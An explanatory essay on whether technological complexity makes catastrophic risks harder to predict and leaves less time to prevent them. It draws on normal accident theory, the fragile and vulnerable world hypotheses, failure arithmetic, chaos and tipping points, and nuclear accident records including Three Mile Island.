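# Technological complexity, the predictability of catastrophic risks and the time available to prevent them

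## What is meant by complexity, predictability and lead time

Researchers of global threats define a catastrophic risk as a risk of loss of life or well-being on a global scale. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of 10% of humanity as a rough anchor for that scale, not a strict threshold. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For most of history, the possible causes of a global catastrophe were natural ones such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Nuclear weapons became another in 1945, and researchers now also study engineered viruses, climate change and advanced AI.

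Some writers argue that growing technological complexity makes catastrophes harder to predict. A related claim is that complexity also shortens the time between a credible warning and the last moment when prevention can still work.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argued for the claim about forecasting in a chapter of BBVA OpenMind's *El próximo paso* (2016), listed by his centre as *Technological Wild Cards* (2017). He writes that natural threats hardly change on the timescale of a civilisation, but human systems do, and human activity makes the processes that keep the planet habitable more complex, interconnected and unpredictable, especially for extreme events. If water stopped flowing from the Himalayas, for example, he would expect drought, failed harvests, famine, financial crisis, mass migration and regional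 wars that might turn nuclear, but he admits he has little idea of the full effect.

In a later essay, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh give two reasons why such threats are hard to predict: the pace of technological progress and the complexity of the interactions between technology and society. They do not say how much each contributes. Project Syndicate's *Escaping the Global Complexity Trap* also combines the two, describing ever more complex technologies that arrive at an accelerating rate in a world nobody understands in detail. Neither passage states outright that the time between a warning and the last chance to act is shrinking. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh come closest to saying so when they discuss a paper about neuroscience and the chemical weapons convention and note that fast technological change puts troubling limits on existing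 governance. Their remark concerns speed, so separate evidence is needed to show whether complexity by itself also shortens the time available.

### Complicated and complex systems

Technological complexity means how many parts a technology or system has and how strongly they depend on one another. A system can have many parts with almost no dependence, such as a thousand solar lamps in a thousand houses, or only a few parts with strong dependence, such as three pumps on a single power supply.

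A system can have many parts and still be predictable. Arnscheidt and colleagues distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. Their example of a complicated system is a jet engine, which they take from Kreienkamp and Pegram's *Governing Complexity* (2020). A jet engine is hard to understand, but an engineer can mostly work out its behaviour from its components and the known relations between them. A complex system behaves in ways that arise only from the interaction of its parts, so someone could know every part and still be surprised by the whole. Ecosystems, economies and food systems are complex. In such systems, a small change can have a large effect, a large change can have a small one, and a disruption in one place can cascade into others.

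Much of this behaviour comes from feedback, which occurs when the state of a system affects that same state. Stabilising feedback damps a change, while destabilising feedback amplifies it. For example, snow reflects sunlight, so warming that melts snow leads to more warming, which melts more snow. Most systems of interest contain several feedbacks, and their strengths can shift as conditions change. A system can therefore look steady for a long time and then change suddenly, which makes forecasts based on the steady period unreliable.

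Whether a system counts as complex also depends on where one draws its boundary. The engine on the wing may be merely complicated, but the air traffic system around it includes weather, crews, airlines and regulators. Engineering X's *Navigating uncertainty in complex systems* locates many of the complexities of modern infrastructure at the boundaries between systems, and warns that people are stretching once-effective risk management methods well beyond the systems they suit.

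Dependence between parts can also make life more predictable, at least in ordinary years. Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter uses food as the example. Trade and storage absorb a poor local harvest, so a connected region suffers less from it than an isolated one would. But a shock too big for the network to absorb can overwhelm all of it and spread from food to energy and water in ways that are hard to foresee. The danger is greatest when the parts are tightly coupled, so that a failure in one reaches others quickly and there is little slack to give people time to intervene.

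### Four questions about a future harm

Predictability is how well one can say beforehand whether a harm will occur, when, by what mechanism and how severely. A forecaster can answer some of these questions well and others hardly at all, though people often treat predictability as a single quantity. Several of Ó hÉigeartaigh's examples show how large this difference can be.

Geologists expect another massive eruption at Yellowstone in the next 20,000 to 40,000 years, and they know what a supervolcano does. They can say whether and how it will happen, but not when, at least not precisely enough for any government to plan a decade around it. For asteroids, even whether an impact will happen is known only as a probability. Ó hÉigeartaigh puts the chance of another impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in a million in our lifetime, based on the roughly 660,000 centuries that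 have passed since. That chance is very small, but the estimate doesn't include a date, and an asteroid could in principle arrive with little notice.

The basic mechanism of climate change is well understood, but its severity is uncertain. He cites a range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of 2.5 to 7.8 °C of warming if the world carries on as before. He thinks warming at the bottom of that range would do serious harm, especially in poorer countries, but would probably not be a global catastrophe. Warming at the top certainly would be. Part of the spread comes from uncertainty about feedbacks, so complexity, in the sense of strong dependence between parts, makes it harder to predict how severe climate change will be but has little effect on predicting whether it will happen.

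Nuclear weapons before 1945 are nearly the reverse case. He writes that trying to predict their development would have been foolish, just as nobody before 1960 could have listed all the effects of the internet. But people could still have thought through what a weapon of enormous destructive power would mean for the world. They could have had a fair idea of how severe the consequences would be without knowing the weapon's design or when it would be built.

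A partial answer is sometimes enough to act on. A food reserve helps whether sunlight is blocked by a volcano, an asteroid or a nuclear war. But banning a dangerous procedure requires knowing which procedure is dangerous. The claim that complexity reduces predictability is therefore incomplete until one specifies which of the four answers gets worse and whether anyone needed that answer to prevent the harm.

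### Lead time, response time and margin

Lead time is the time from the first credible warning to the last moment at which prevention still works. Response time is the time a society or an organisation needs to turn a warning into an effective measure. The margin is the difference between them:

margin = lead time − response time

Prevention is possible only if the margin is positive.

Suppose a hazard will arrive in ten years, nobody notices it for the first three, and a rule that would prevent it takes five years to make and enforce. The lead time is seven years, which leaves a margin of two. If the hazard develops twice as fast, it arrives after five years. If people still need three years to notice it, the lead time is two years, which is too short to make and enforce the rule. Even if they also notice it twice as fast, the margin is still negative, because the lead time is three and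 a half years and the rule still takes five.

| Invented case | Hazard arrives (years) | Warning comes (years) | Lead time (years) | Response time (years) | Margin (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Twice as fast, noticed no sooner | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Twice as fast, noticed twice as fast | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Same speed, noticed later | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
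| Same speed, slower rule | 10 | 3 | 7 | 8 | −1 |

The last two rows matter most for the argument about complexity because nothing in them speeds up. If complexity hides a danger for three more years, lead time shrinks because predictability got worse, so the claim about time follows from the claim about predictability. If complexity means that more agencies, firms and countries have to agree on a rule, the rule takes longer, and the margin disappears even though lead time is unchanged. The claim that complexity "leaves less time" could mean either of these, or that technology is moving faster, and the evidence for each is different.

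The last moment for prevention can come well before the harm does. Climate scientists discuss thresholds beyond which a change, such as the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, becomes irreversible. Once a system has crossed one, a preventive measure is too late even if the damage has not yet occurred. In the starting case, a point of no return two years before the hazard arrives would reduce the margin to zero. The definition of a "credible" warning also needs care. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how scientists sincerely disagree at first when someone identifies a new way in which a product causes harm, and how people with money at stake join the argument. Two historians could therefore date the first credible warning years apart and measure different lead times from the same events.

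### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting early is the obvious way to get a larger margin. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British historian of science, explained why early action is hard to justify. While a technology is young, people could control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to have a reason to. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes a shorter version of his argument: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him.

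The effects of a young technology are hard to predict because it has no settled form, and many of its effects depend on which products people build with it, how many they sell and how everyone else adjusts. Later, the technology is hard to change because companies, workers and customers have come to rely on it and have reasons to keep it as it is. The car, which Collingridge studied, followed this course. Manufacturers had put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators began to clean them up.

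The dilemma means that response time grows while people wait, so a late warning reduces the margin in two ways. Suppose that in the starting case each extra year before the warning adds six months to the time the rule takes. If people notice the hazard after four years instead of three, lead time falls by a year and response time rises by six months, so the margin shrinks from two years to six months.

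This reasoning applies regardless of how many parts a technology has or how strongly they depend on one another, so it covers even a single chemical. Industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys ozone in the stratosphere. The compounds were a simple technology, and the unforeseen interactions took place in the atmosphere. An example of late warning and difficult control is therefore not enough to show an effect of technological complexity.

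Complexity might still make the dilemma worse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as separate conditions. The paths to disaster in systems such as nuclear power stations, civil aviation and large electrical grids are difficult to calculate in advance. Calculating them is hardest just after a major innovation, which alters several paths at once, and becomes easier as operators gain experience with a stable design. If that is right, the effect of complexity depends on how often engineers change the system, because a design that they rebuild every year may never become better understood.

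The two meanings of complexity affect control differently. Genus and Stirling explain that a system of many small units leaves a society far more options than dependence on a few very large ones with specialised, expensive infrastructure. More parts can therefore make a technology easier to correct, provided the parts do not depend heavily on one another. Collingridge similarly recommends keeping several options open, choosing technologies whose mistakes people can undo, and making performance less sensitive to error. These remedies mostly work by shortening the time needed to respond, and none of them requires a better forecast.

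There is also a fair case that complexity is not what makes technological risks hard to control. The industrial democracies' record on pollution and safety refutes the dilemma's literal implication that nobody can ever control such a risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power and aviation among the successes, because they concentrate the danger in facilities or designs that competent organisations can watch closely, and because hardly anyone objects to strict control. It concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge very rare failures. In its survey of environmental problems, a newly discovered mechanism of harm is the better predictor of delay and conflict. An old product can cause years of trouble once somebody discovers a new way it does damage, whereas a new factory that emits a familiar pollutant poses a familiar problem.

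### The evidence and its common difficulty

Evidence on the two claims comes from theories of complex systems, accident records and models of technological acceleration. Forecasting researchers have measured how errors grow in forecasts of technology trends and have scored experts' predictions. Others have tested strategic foresight, a set of organised methods that institutions use to prepare for several possible futures. Case histories supply the dates of warnings and controls, and recent measurements of AI systems show how far people could predict a technology still in rapid development. All of this evidence is difficult to interpret because complex technologies are often also new, quickly developed and secret. The first atomic bombs had many interdependent parts, rested on new physics, took only a few years to build and came out of a secret programme, and any one of those facts could explain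 why most outsiders did not see them coming. To isolate the effect of complexity, researchers could compare an old, slow-changing and public technology that has many interdependent parts, such as an electrical grid, with a simple new one, such as a freshly synthesised chemical, but such clear-cut pairs are rare.

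## Theory: why complex systems might fail in ways nobody foresees

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of why complex systems fail. He set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated in 1999) and later summarised it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. Perrow argues that people cannot foresee how a failure will unfold because some connections between parts are hidden, and that they lack the time to stop it once it has begun because the parts are tightly coupled.

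### Normal accident theory

Perrow starts from the premise that people can't make anything perfect. Failures can come from a system's design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Designers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms, which deal well with one failure at a time. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures happen together and interact in a way that no designer anticipated and no procedure or training course covered. Each would have been harmless alone, but together they get past the safeguards.

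Perrow calls the property that allows such combinations "interactive complexity". If a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage, a fault in the later stage can affect the earlier one. Other parts interact only because they are next to each other, as when oil from a gash in a tanker's hull seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room. Designers may also build in a connection that operators use so rarely that everyone forgets it. Operators often can't see these interactions directly, and Perrow adds that people who do see them may not believe them. For some critical period, the people who have to deal with the accident can't make sense of it.

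A system can have many parts but little interactive complexity. Making fighter aircraft is not simple, but Perrow calls the process linear because its steps follow a planned order. He classes a university as complex, although it has little sophisticated technology, because its parts affect one another in so many unplanned ways. Interactive complexity is therefore about dependence between parts, especially dependence that nobody has noticed, and only loosely about how many parts there are. It is also a matter of degree, since most interactions are planned and visible even in the most complex systems.

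Tight coupling is the other half of the theory. Perrow calls a system tightly coupled if it has little slack, its processes can't wait, its steps have a fixed order and there is only one way to reach the goal. Designers of such a system have to think of every buffer and substitute in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them. Perrow charts systems by their interactions and their coupling, which gives four combinations.

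| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Complex interactions | Nuclear plant: the failure is a surprise and there is little time to correct it | University: surprises are common, but people can find substitutes or reverse a decision |
| Linear interactions | Dam: people understand the failure but may be unable to stop it | Assembly line: people understand the failure and can stop the line |

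Perrow doubts that better management can make the systems in the top left cell safe. Tight coupling calls for central control, because the response has to be immediate and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system, but complex interactions call for decentralised control, because only the operators on the spot can work out what an odd combination of small failures is doing. He thinks an organisation can hardly do both at once, though researchers of "high-reliability organisations" disagree.

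Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, not because they are frequent. He compares them to death, which is normal for people although each of us dies only once. He thus predicts that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have an accident, but not when or by what mechanism. That makes the theory hard to refute, since a long run without accidents is compatible with it. His classification of systems has a similar weakness. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes a footnote in which he concedes that he may have inferred how complex and tightly coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, the classification can't also explain those accidents.

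Perrow's argument also does not connect the time operators have to respond to an accident with the time society has to prevent one. Tight coupling shortens the first by minutes or hours, while the claim that complexity shortens lead time is mostly about the years in which a government could pass a law or a company could change a product. A government could have decades of warning that a type of reactor is dangerous even if the reactor's operators would have only minutes to respond once something went wrong.

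Perrow narrowed the theory after 2000. Many people had feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together and bring down everything that relied on them. Many failures did occur, but they stayed isolated. In *Accidents, Normal* he partly credits repairs made beforehand, but he also concludes that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought. He writes that the theory suits single hard-wired systems, such as a nuclear plant or an aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. Applying it to civilisation as a whole therefore requires a further argument.

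### Fragile worlds and vulnerable worlds

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), the risk researcher David Manheim proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems on which civilisation depends will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He uses farming as an example. An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. Losing any of them could eventually have stopped the farm, but the farmer could borrow from neighbours, who rarely had the same trouble at the same time. A modern farm depends on satellites, specialised chips and remote servers, and a fault in one of those can affect thousands of farms at once.

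The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Manheim says how each could be false:

- New technologies keep trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport. This would be false if future technologies favoured robustness in all of them. Distributed computing that tolerates faults arguably improves both efficiency and robustness already.
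- Economic growth doesn't produce such abundance that robustness becomes cheap. This would be false in the future that Eric Drexler calls "Paretotopia", where resources outrun demand, unless fiercer competition used up the surplus.
- Fragility stays hard to find, so people fail to anticipate at least some failures. This would be false if finding weaknesses became easy, because engineers could then add specific backups against the exact failures they had identified.

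Manheim considers the last assumption particularly critical, but it is a version of the claim that complexity makes failures harder to predict, so his hypothesis can't be evidence for that claim. He supports the assumption with examples. Car makers had tried to protect their supplies of components, but when the 2011 tsunami in Japan closed a factory, they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it. Research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers one step further back. Such shared dependence is evidently common and easy to overlook, though researchers could measure it once they looked.

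Manheim argues that fragile systems would bring about a collapse only if they had no simpler replacement, if failures were rare enough for people to keep building past the point where they could repair or replace what they have, and if failures either set one another off or shared a single cause. A moderate investment in safety may remove the small failures that would have exposed a weakness, so the eventual failure strikes a larger and more interconnected system. By then the old equipment is gone and the workers who knew the old methods have retired. Manheim imagines people finding the problem four or five steps past the last safe design, when there is no longer time to go back. In this account, complexity delays the warning and lengthens the response. Of these theories, this one comes closest to implying that complexity itself leaves less time for prevention.

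*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to which Manheim was responding, describes a different danger. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stay silent without spreading the secret by telling them why, and others would have rediscovered it anyway.

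Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

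Manheim adds that a civilisation could also collapse under an accumulation of white and grey balls, none of them deadly alone. The two hypotheses are compatible but call for different measures. Bostrom considers much stronger policing and global governance. Manheim thinks global governance would help against fragility too, but policing would not, because a fragile system can collapse without anyone intending harm. He would fund technologies that make systems more resilient. The EA Forum's topic page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* describes a weaker version, in which collapse is not inevitable but could matter as much as extinction, because rebuilding might be very difficult or might produce a society with worse values.

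Bostrom's thought experiment counts against the claim about complexity, since the imaginary bomb is dangerous because it is so simple. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. When Bostrom wrote, more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons. A long series of difficult steps, each depending on the last, gives governments more time to intervene and more points at which to do so. Complexity in a weapon's production can therefore lengthen the time available to prevent a catastrophe, even if complexity in the systems that feed and supply people shortens it. Neither author attaches a date or a yearly rate to his hypothesis, so there is no way to tell how much time either danger leaves.

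### What the arithmetic shows about dependence

Manheim uses a simple formula for a system that stops if any one of its parts stops. Suppose that each part i fails with probability Fᵢ over some period and that the parts fail independently. The probability that the system fails is then

1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

If a system needs every part to work and the parts fail independently, its chance of surviving is the product of the parts' chances of surviving. If, for example, each part has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, a system of 100 parts has a 9.5% chance of failing that year (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and a system of 1,000 parts has a 63% chance.

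The chance of failure depends on backups as well as the number of parts. If each of the 1,000 parts has a duplicate, the system stops only when both copies of the same part fail. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing a particular pair in a given year is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million, and the chance of losing at least one of the 1,000 pairs is about 0.1%. But if a tenth of failures strike both copies at once, perhaps because they share a power supply or a design flaw, each pair has a 0.01% chance of a shared failure, and the system fails in about 9.5% of years.

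| System (each part fails in 0.1% of years) | Chance of system failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 100 parts, no backups | 9.5% |
| 1,000 parts, no backups | 63% |
| 1,000 parts, two copies of each, independent failures | 0.1% |
| 1,000 parts, two copies of each, a tenth of failures strike both | about 9.5% |
| 1,000 parts, three copies of each, a tenth of failures strike all three | about 9.5% |
| 1,000 parts, two copies of each, a hundredth of failures strike both | about 1% |

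A third copy barely reduces the risk, because a shared failure disables all three. Reducing the fraction of failures that are shared from a tenth to a hundredth lowers the risk to about 1%. Simplifying the system to get the same result would mean removing 900 of the 1,000 parts. So once a system has backups, dependence between failures affects the risk more than the number of parts does.

Shared failures also seem to be the hardest part of this calculation to estimate. Engineers can measure how often a single part fails by testing many copies of it. But shared failures are much rarer, at one per 10,000 pairs a year in this example, and laboratory tests of separate copies may leave out whatever the copies share in the field. An engineer who knows F exactly but is unsure whether the shared fraction is zero or a tenth can only say that the risk lies between 0.1% and 9.5%. Adding parts doesn't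 cause that uncertainty if the engineer knows they are independent.

Dependence between parts can also make failure less likely. If all 1,000 parts without backups always failed together, the system would fail in only 0.1% of years instead of 63%, because the failures would all happen in the same few years. Arnscheidt and colleagues make a similar point by imagining 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one falls they all do. The same is true of the food trade. Such joint failures matter here because a global catastrophe requires many things to fail at once. Ten food regions that each lose their harvest independently in 1% of years would almost never lose all ten harvests in the same year, while ten that always fail together would do so about once a century. Manheim accepts that, under his own hypothesis, several large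 failures at once would be extremely unlikely if failures stayed uncorrelated, so complete collapse depends on failures becoming more correlated or individually larger.

### Chaos and tipping points

People miss the failures described above because they don't know about a connection. In some systems, prediction has limits even for someone who knows every connection and rule.

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Weather is the familiar example. If the initial measurement error is δ, the largest error a forecaster can tolerate is Δ, and errors grow at a rate λ, then the forecast stays useful for a time of roughly

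T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

The time span of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurements add little time. Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast becomes useless once the error is 1,000 times its initial size. That takes about ten doublings, or 20 days. Instruments that are ten times as precise add fewer than seven days, and instruments that are 1,000 times as precise extend the forecast to about 40 days. If an effective response takes 60 days, even the 40-day forecast comes about 20 days too late.

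Even a system with few parts can be chaotic, such as a pendulum hanging from another pendulum. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz demonstrated the effect in 1963 with a model of only three variables. Chaos requires the parts to affect one another in a nonlinear way, so it is another case where the kind of dependence matters more than the number of parts. It rules out some predictions but not others. Nobody can forecast a storm on a particular day next year, but meteorologists can estimate how often storms of a given strength occur, so a planner can still decide how high to build a sea wall. Whether societies or technologies are chaotic in this strict sense is much less clear than it is for the weather, and the formula can't be applied to them without an estimate of λ.

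Tipping points pose a different problem, because a small change sets off a large one that sustains itself and is hard to reverse. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described signals that might warn of one. A system approaching a tipping point is like a ball in a valley that is becoming shallower. The ball returns to the bottom more slowly after each nudge and swings more widely before it finally rolls out. In a simple model, if half of each disturbance remains a year later, the variance of the system's state is about 1.3 times that of the yearly shocks. If nine tenths remains, it is about 5.3 times. Monitoring the variance could therefore give a warning even when the system is complex and its mechanism is poorly understood.

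The signals give both false alarms and misses, as the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings have argued. A single large shock can throw the ball out of a deep valley without any slow recovery beforehand to serve as a warning. The swings can also widen merely because the shocks have become larger, which gives a false alarm. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that the signals have so far often worked better for explaining past transitions than for predicting new ones. Someone who starts from a known collapse knows where to look, and does not have to count the systems that showed the same signal but did not collapse.

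False alarms are a bigger problem when few systems are close to tipping. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 systems are about to tip, and that a test detects eight of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990. Only eight of the 107 alarms would be real. A government could reasonably refuse to treat any one of them as credible, and lead time is counted from the first credible warning. The method also needs a long record of the system in a steady state. This obstacle comes from novelty rather than complexity, because even a simple new technology has no such record.

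### What systemic risk does to risk assessment

A conventional risk assessment lists what could go wrong and estimates how likely and how harmful each item is. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that this works badly for global catastrophes because it treats the hazard as the whole risk. They divide risk into four parts. A hazard is the event or process that could start a catastrophe, such as a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Vulnerability is whatever determines how much harm a given hazard does. Amplification is the growth of damage beyond the direct impact, as when a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. For instance, spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the planet, but if the spraying stopped suddenly, the planet would warm very quickly.

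Arnscheidt and colleagues think vulnerability has grown because the world is more interconnected, less diverse and more reliant on advanced technology that no individual fully understands. Food is an example of all three trends. Food trade has grown substantially, a few staple grains, companies and countries dominate production, and most people now depend on industrial farming to survive. They acknowledge benefits such as higher yields, but suggest that each trend has still made global catastrophe more likely and potentially more severe. Their article is a conceptual review with no new data, so they give a reason to expect this effect but don't measure it.

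This creates what they call "deep uncertainty" for anyone assessing the risks. Nobody can know the full state of the global system, with all its connections and dependencies, and a system like that can change abruptly. Assessors therefore don't know, or can't agree on, either the full set of possible outcomes or their probabilities. This is a stronger claim than the one about shared failures in the arithmetic above, where the engineer knew that the system might stop and was unsure only how often. Under deep uncertainty, some outcomes are missing from the list, so the estimate of total risk can be badly wrong even if the probability of each listed hazard is precise.

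Predicting or preventing a failure doesn't always require a complete picture of the system, though. Someone who sees that the ladders are tied together can predict that they will fall together, and can cut the rope, without knowing which ladder will slip or why. Arnscheidt and colleagues give similar advice. They recommend better ways of combining expert judgement, but they also want governments to stop aiming for certainty and to invest in resilience, which helps against hazards that nobody listed. They also warn that any institution set up to govern the system becomes part of it and could make matters worse.

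### Modular design, planned backups and better models

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her co-authors object that Perrow treats complexity and coupling as facts of nature when engineers mostly choose them. A nuclear reaction may be fast and leave little room for error, but engineers can still choose how to design the plant around it. Leveson and her colleagues suspect that Perrow generalised from American nuclear power, where one basic design dominated for political reasons. Engineers can divide a system into modules with few, controlled connections between them. Air traffic controllers do something similar when they split the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. This helps with both complexity and coupling, because there are fewer paths by which a failure can spread for engineers to discover, and a failure takes longer to travel along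 them.

Perrow largely agrees about the remedy. In *Accidents, Normal* he recommends decoupling dangerous systems, and he sees no engineering need to store spent fuel on top of a reactor. The disagreement is about whether people will pay for decoupling. Loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. Canadian reactors, he reports, are more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. Manheim argues that companies will spend less on robustness than would be best for everyone, because a company can lose no more than its own business and doesn't bear the further losses that its failure causes elsewhere. On this argument, fragility is a problem of incentives, which regulation could change without making anything easier to predict.

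Planned redundancy has worked better than Perrow's theory might suggest. Manheim concedes that computer networks are not fragile, even though individual computers fail all the time, because engineers designed the networks to cope. But the engineers planned for the faults they expected. Different species in an ecosystem can do the same job, so a disease that kills one may spare the others, whereas two copies of the same program contain the same bugs. As the calculation showed, a backup copy prevents only the failures that the copies don't share.

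Perrow argues that backups and other safeguards may also cause new kinds of accident, because they add complexity. Leveson and colleagues agree that redundancy doesn't protect against design errors, but they reject the conclusion that every attempt at safety adds complexity. An engineer can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or fit plugs that can't go into the wrong socket. They also describe accidents in which every part works as specified. Manheim's formula omits these because it counts only failed parts. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, would have been lost even with every F at zero, because its software mistook a normal signal from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines.

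Better models could help with interactions like that one, and they most directly challenge Manheim's assumption that fragility stays hidden. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, an optimistic reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the image of drawing balls blindly from an urn. He argues that technologies build on one another in steps that engineers can explain, so researchers could map which ones lead to which and locate dangerous inventions before anyone makes them. He compares the task to a mechanic's knowledge of a car. The mechanic doesn't know the specification of each of its tens of thousands of parts, but knows which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail.

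Ćirković admits that a critic might call the problem too complex to map. He answers mainly that experts have often declared things impossible that later became routine. That is a reason to keep trying, but it isn't evidence that a map would work. The comparison with the mechanic is also less encouraging than it looks, because mechanics learn what tends to fail by repairing many cars of the same model, and a car is more complicated than complex. A map of single technologies might reveal something like Bostrom's easy bomb, but finding Manheim's kind of danger would require checking combinations. A thousand technologies form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, though most of these are surely harmless and a good model could rule out whole classes at once.

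Perrow's account suggests that this kind of learning does happen. In *Accidents, Normal* he writes that many systems began as complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all became more linear or more loosely coupled over time. He thinks nuclear power might follow. Those improvements came from experience, including accidents. Learning this way is acceptable for a chemical plant, but not for a failure that could kill a tenth of humanity.

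## Accident records: how complex systems have failed in practice

### Three Mile Island

The accident that led Perrow to his theory began at four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves on their pipes closed, so no water got through for the first eight minutes. The reactor's own cooling water heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut itself down. The relief valve should have closed again after about ten seconds, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident*, but it stuck open and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.

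According to the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. This was because the lamp on the panel showed only whether the valve had electric power, not its position. The regulator's older *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* adds that no instrument showed how much water covered the core. The operators judged this from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the cooling system. That level was high even though the reactor was losing water, because steam elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* reports that water was then leaving the reactor at more than 800 gallons a minute and entering at 50 gallons a minute.

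The valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. For most of that time, the operators could have reduced the accident to a minor fault by closing a second valve behind the first or leaving the emergency pumps on, but they didn't because they misunderstood what was happening. Perrow's account of hidden interactions therefore fits the accident very well. Tight coupling explains less of it, since the operators had time to act.

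The same mistake had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, so no harm followed. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, warned in early 1978 that the outcome could be much worse at full power. *Operational Reactor Safety*, a set of MIT lecture notes, says that neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed the information on to other plants. The notes also say that a 1975 study of reactor risks had already identified small coolant leaks as the dominant contributors to accidents. People could have known the mechanism about 18 months in advance, and a letter to the operators of similar plants would have been an effective response.

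### Nuclear accidents as a statistical record

A single accident shows how a system can fail but not how often or how badly it will fail. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collects 174 accidents at nuclear energy facilities between 1946 and 2014. It counts any unintended event that killed at least one person or did at least $50,000 of damage, and it gives losses in 2013 dollars, adding $6 million for each death. Because small accidents often go unreported, most of its analysis uses only those that cost over $20 million.

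The frequency of such accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped markedly after Chernobyl in 1986, and then levelled off. Wheatley and colleagues estimate a current rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one accident a year across the 388 reactors then running. They assume that accidents at separate plants are independent, and a simple model based on that assumption fits the counts well, so in this sense nuclear accidents are quite predictable.

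Their severity is not. The typical accident became cheaper after Three Mile Island, with the median loss falling from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, though better reporting of small accidents may account for part of the fall. At the same time, very large losses became more likely than the older pattern implied. For accidents since 1980, the probability that a loss exceeds x million dollars, given that it exceeds 20 million, is roughly

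P(loss > x) = (20/x)^0.55

A loss ten times as large is therefore only about 3.5 times as rare. About 8% of accidents in this group would cost more than $2 billion, and 0.6% would cost more than $200 billion. If losses instead followed an exponential distribution with the same median, the chance of exceeding $2 billion would be about one in 30 billion.

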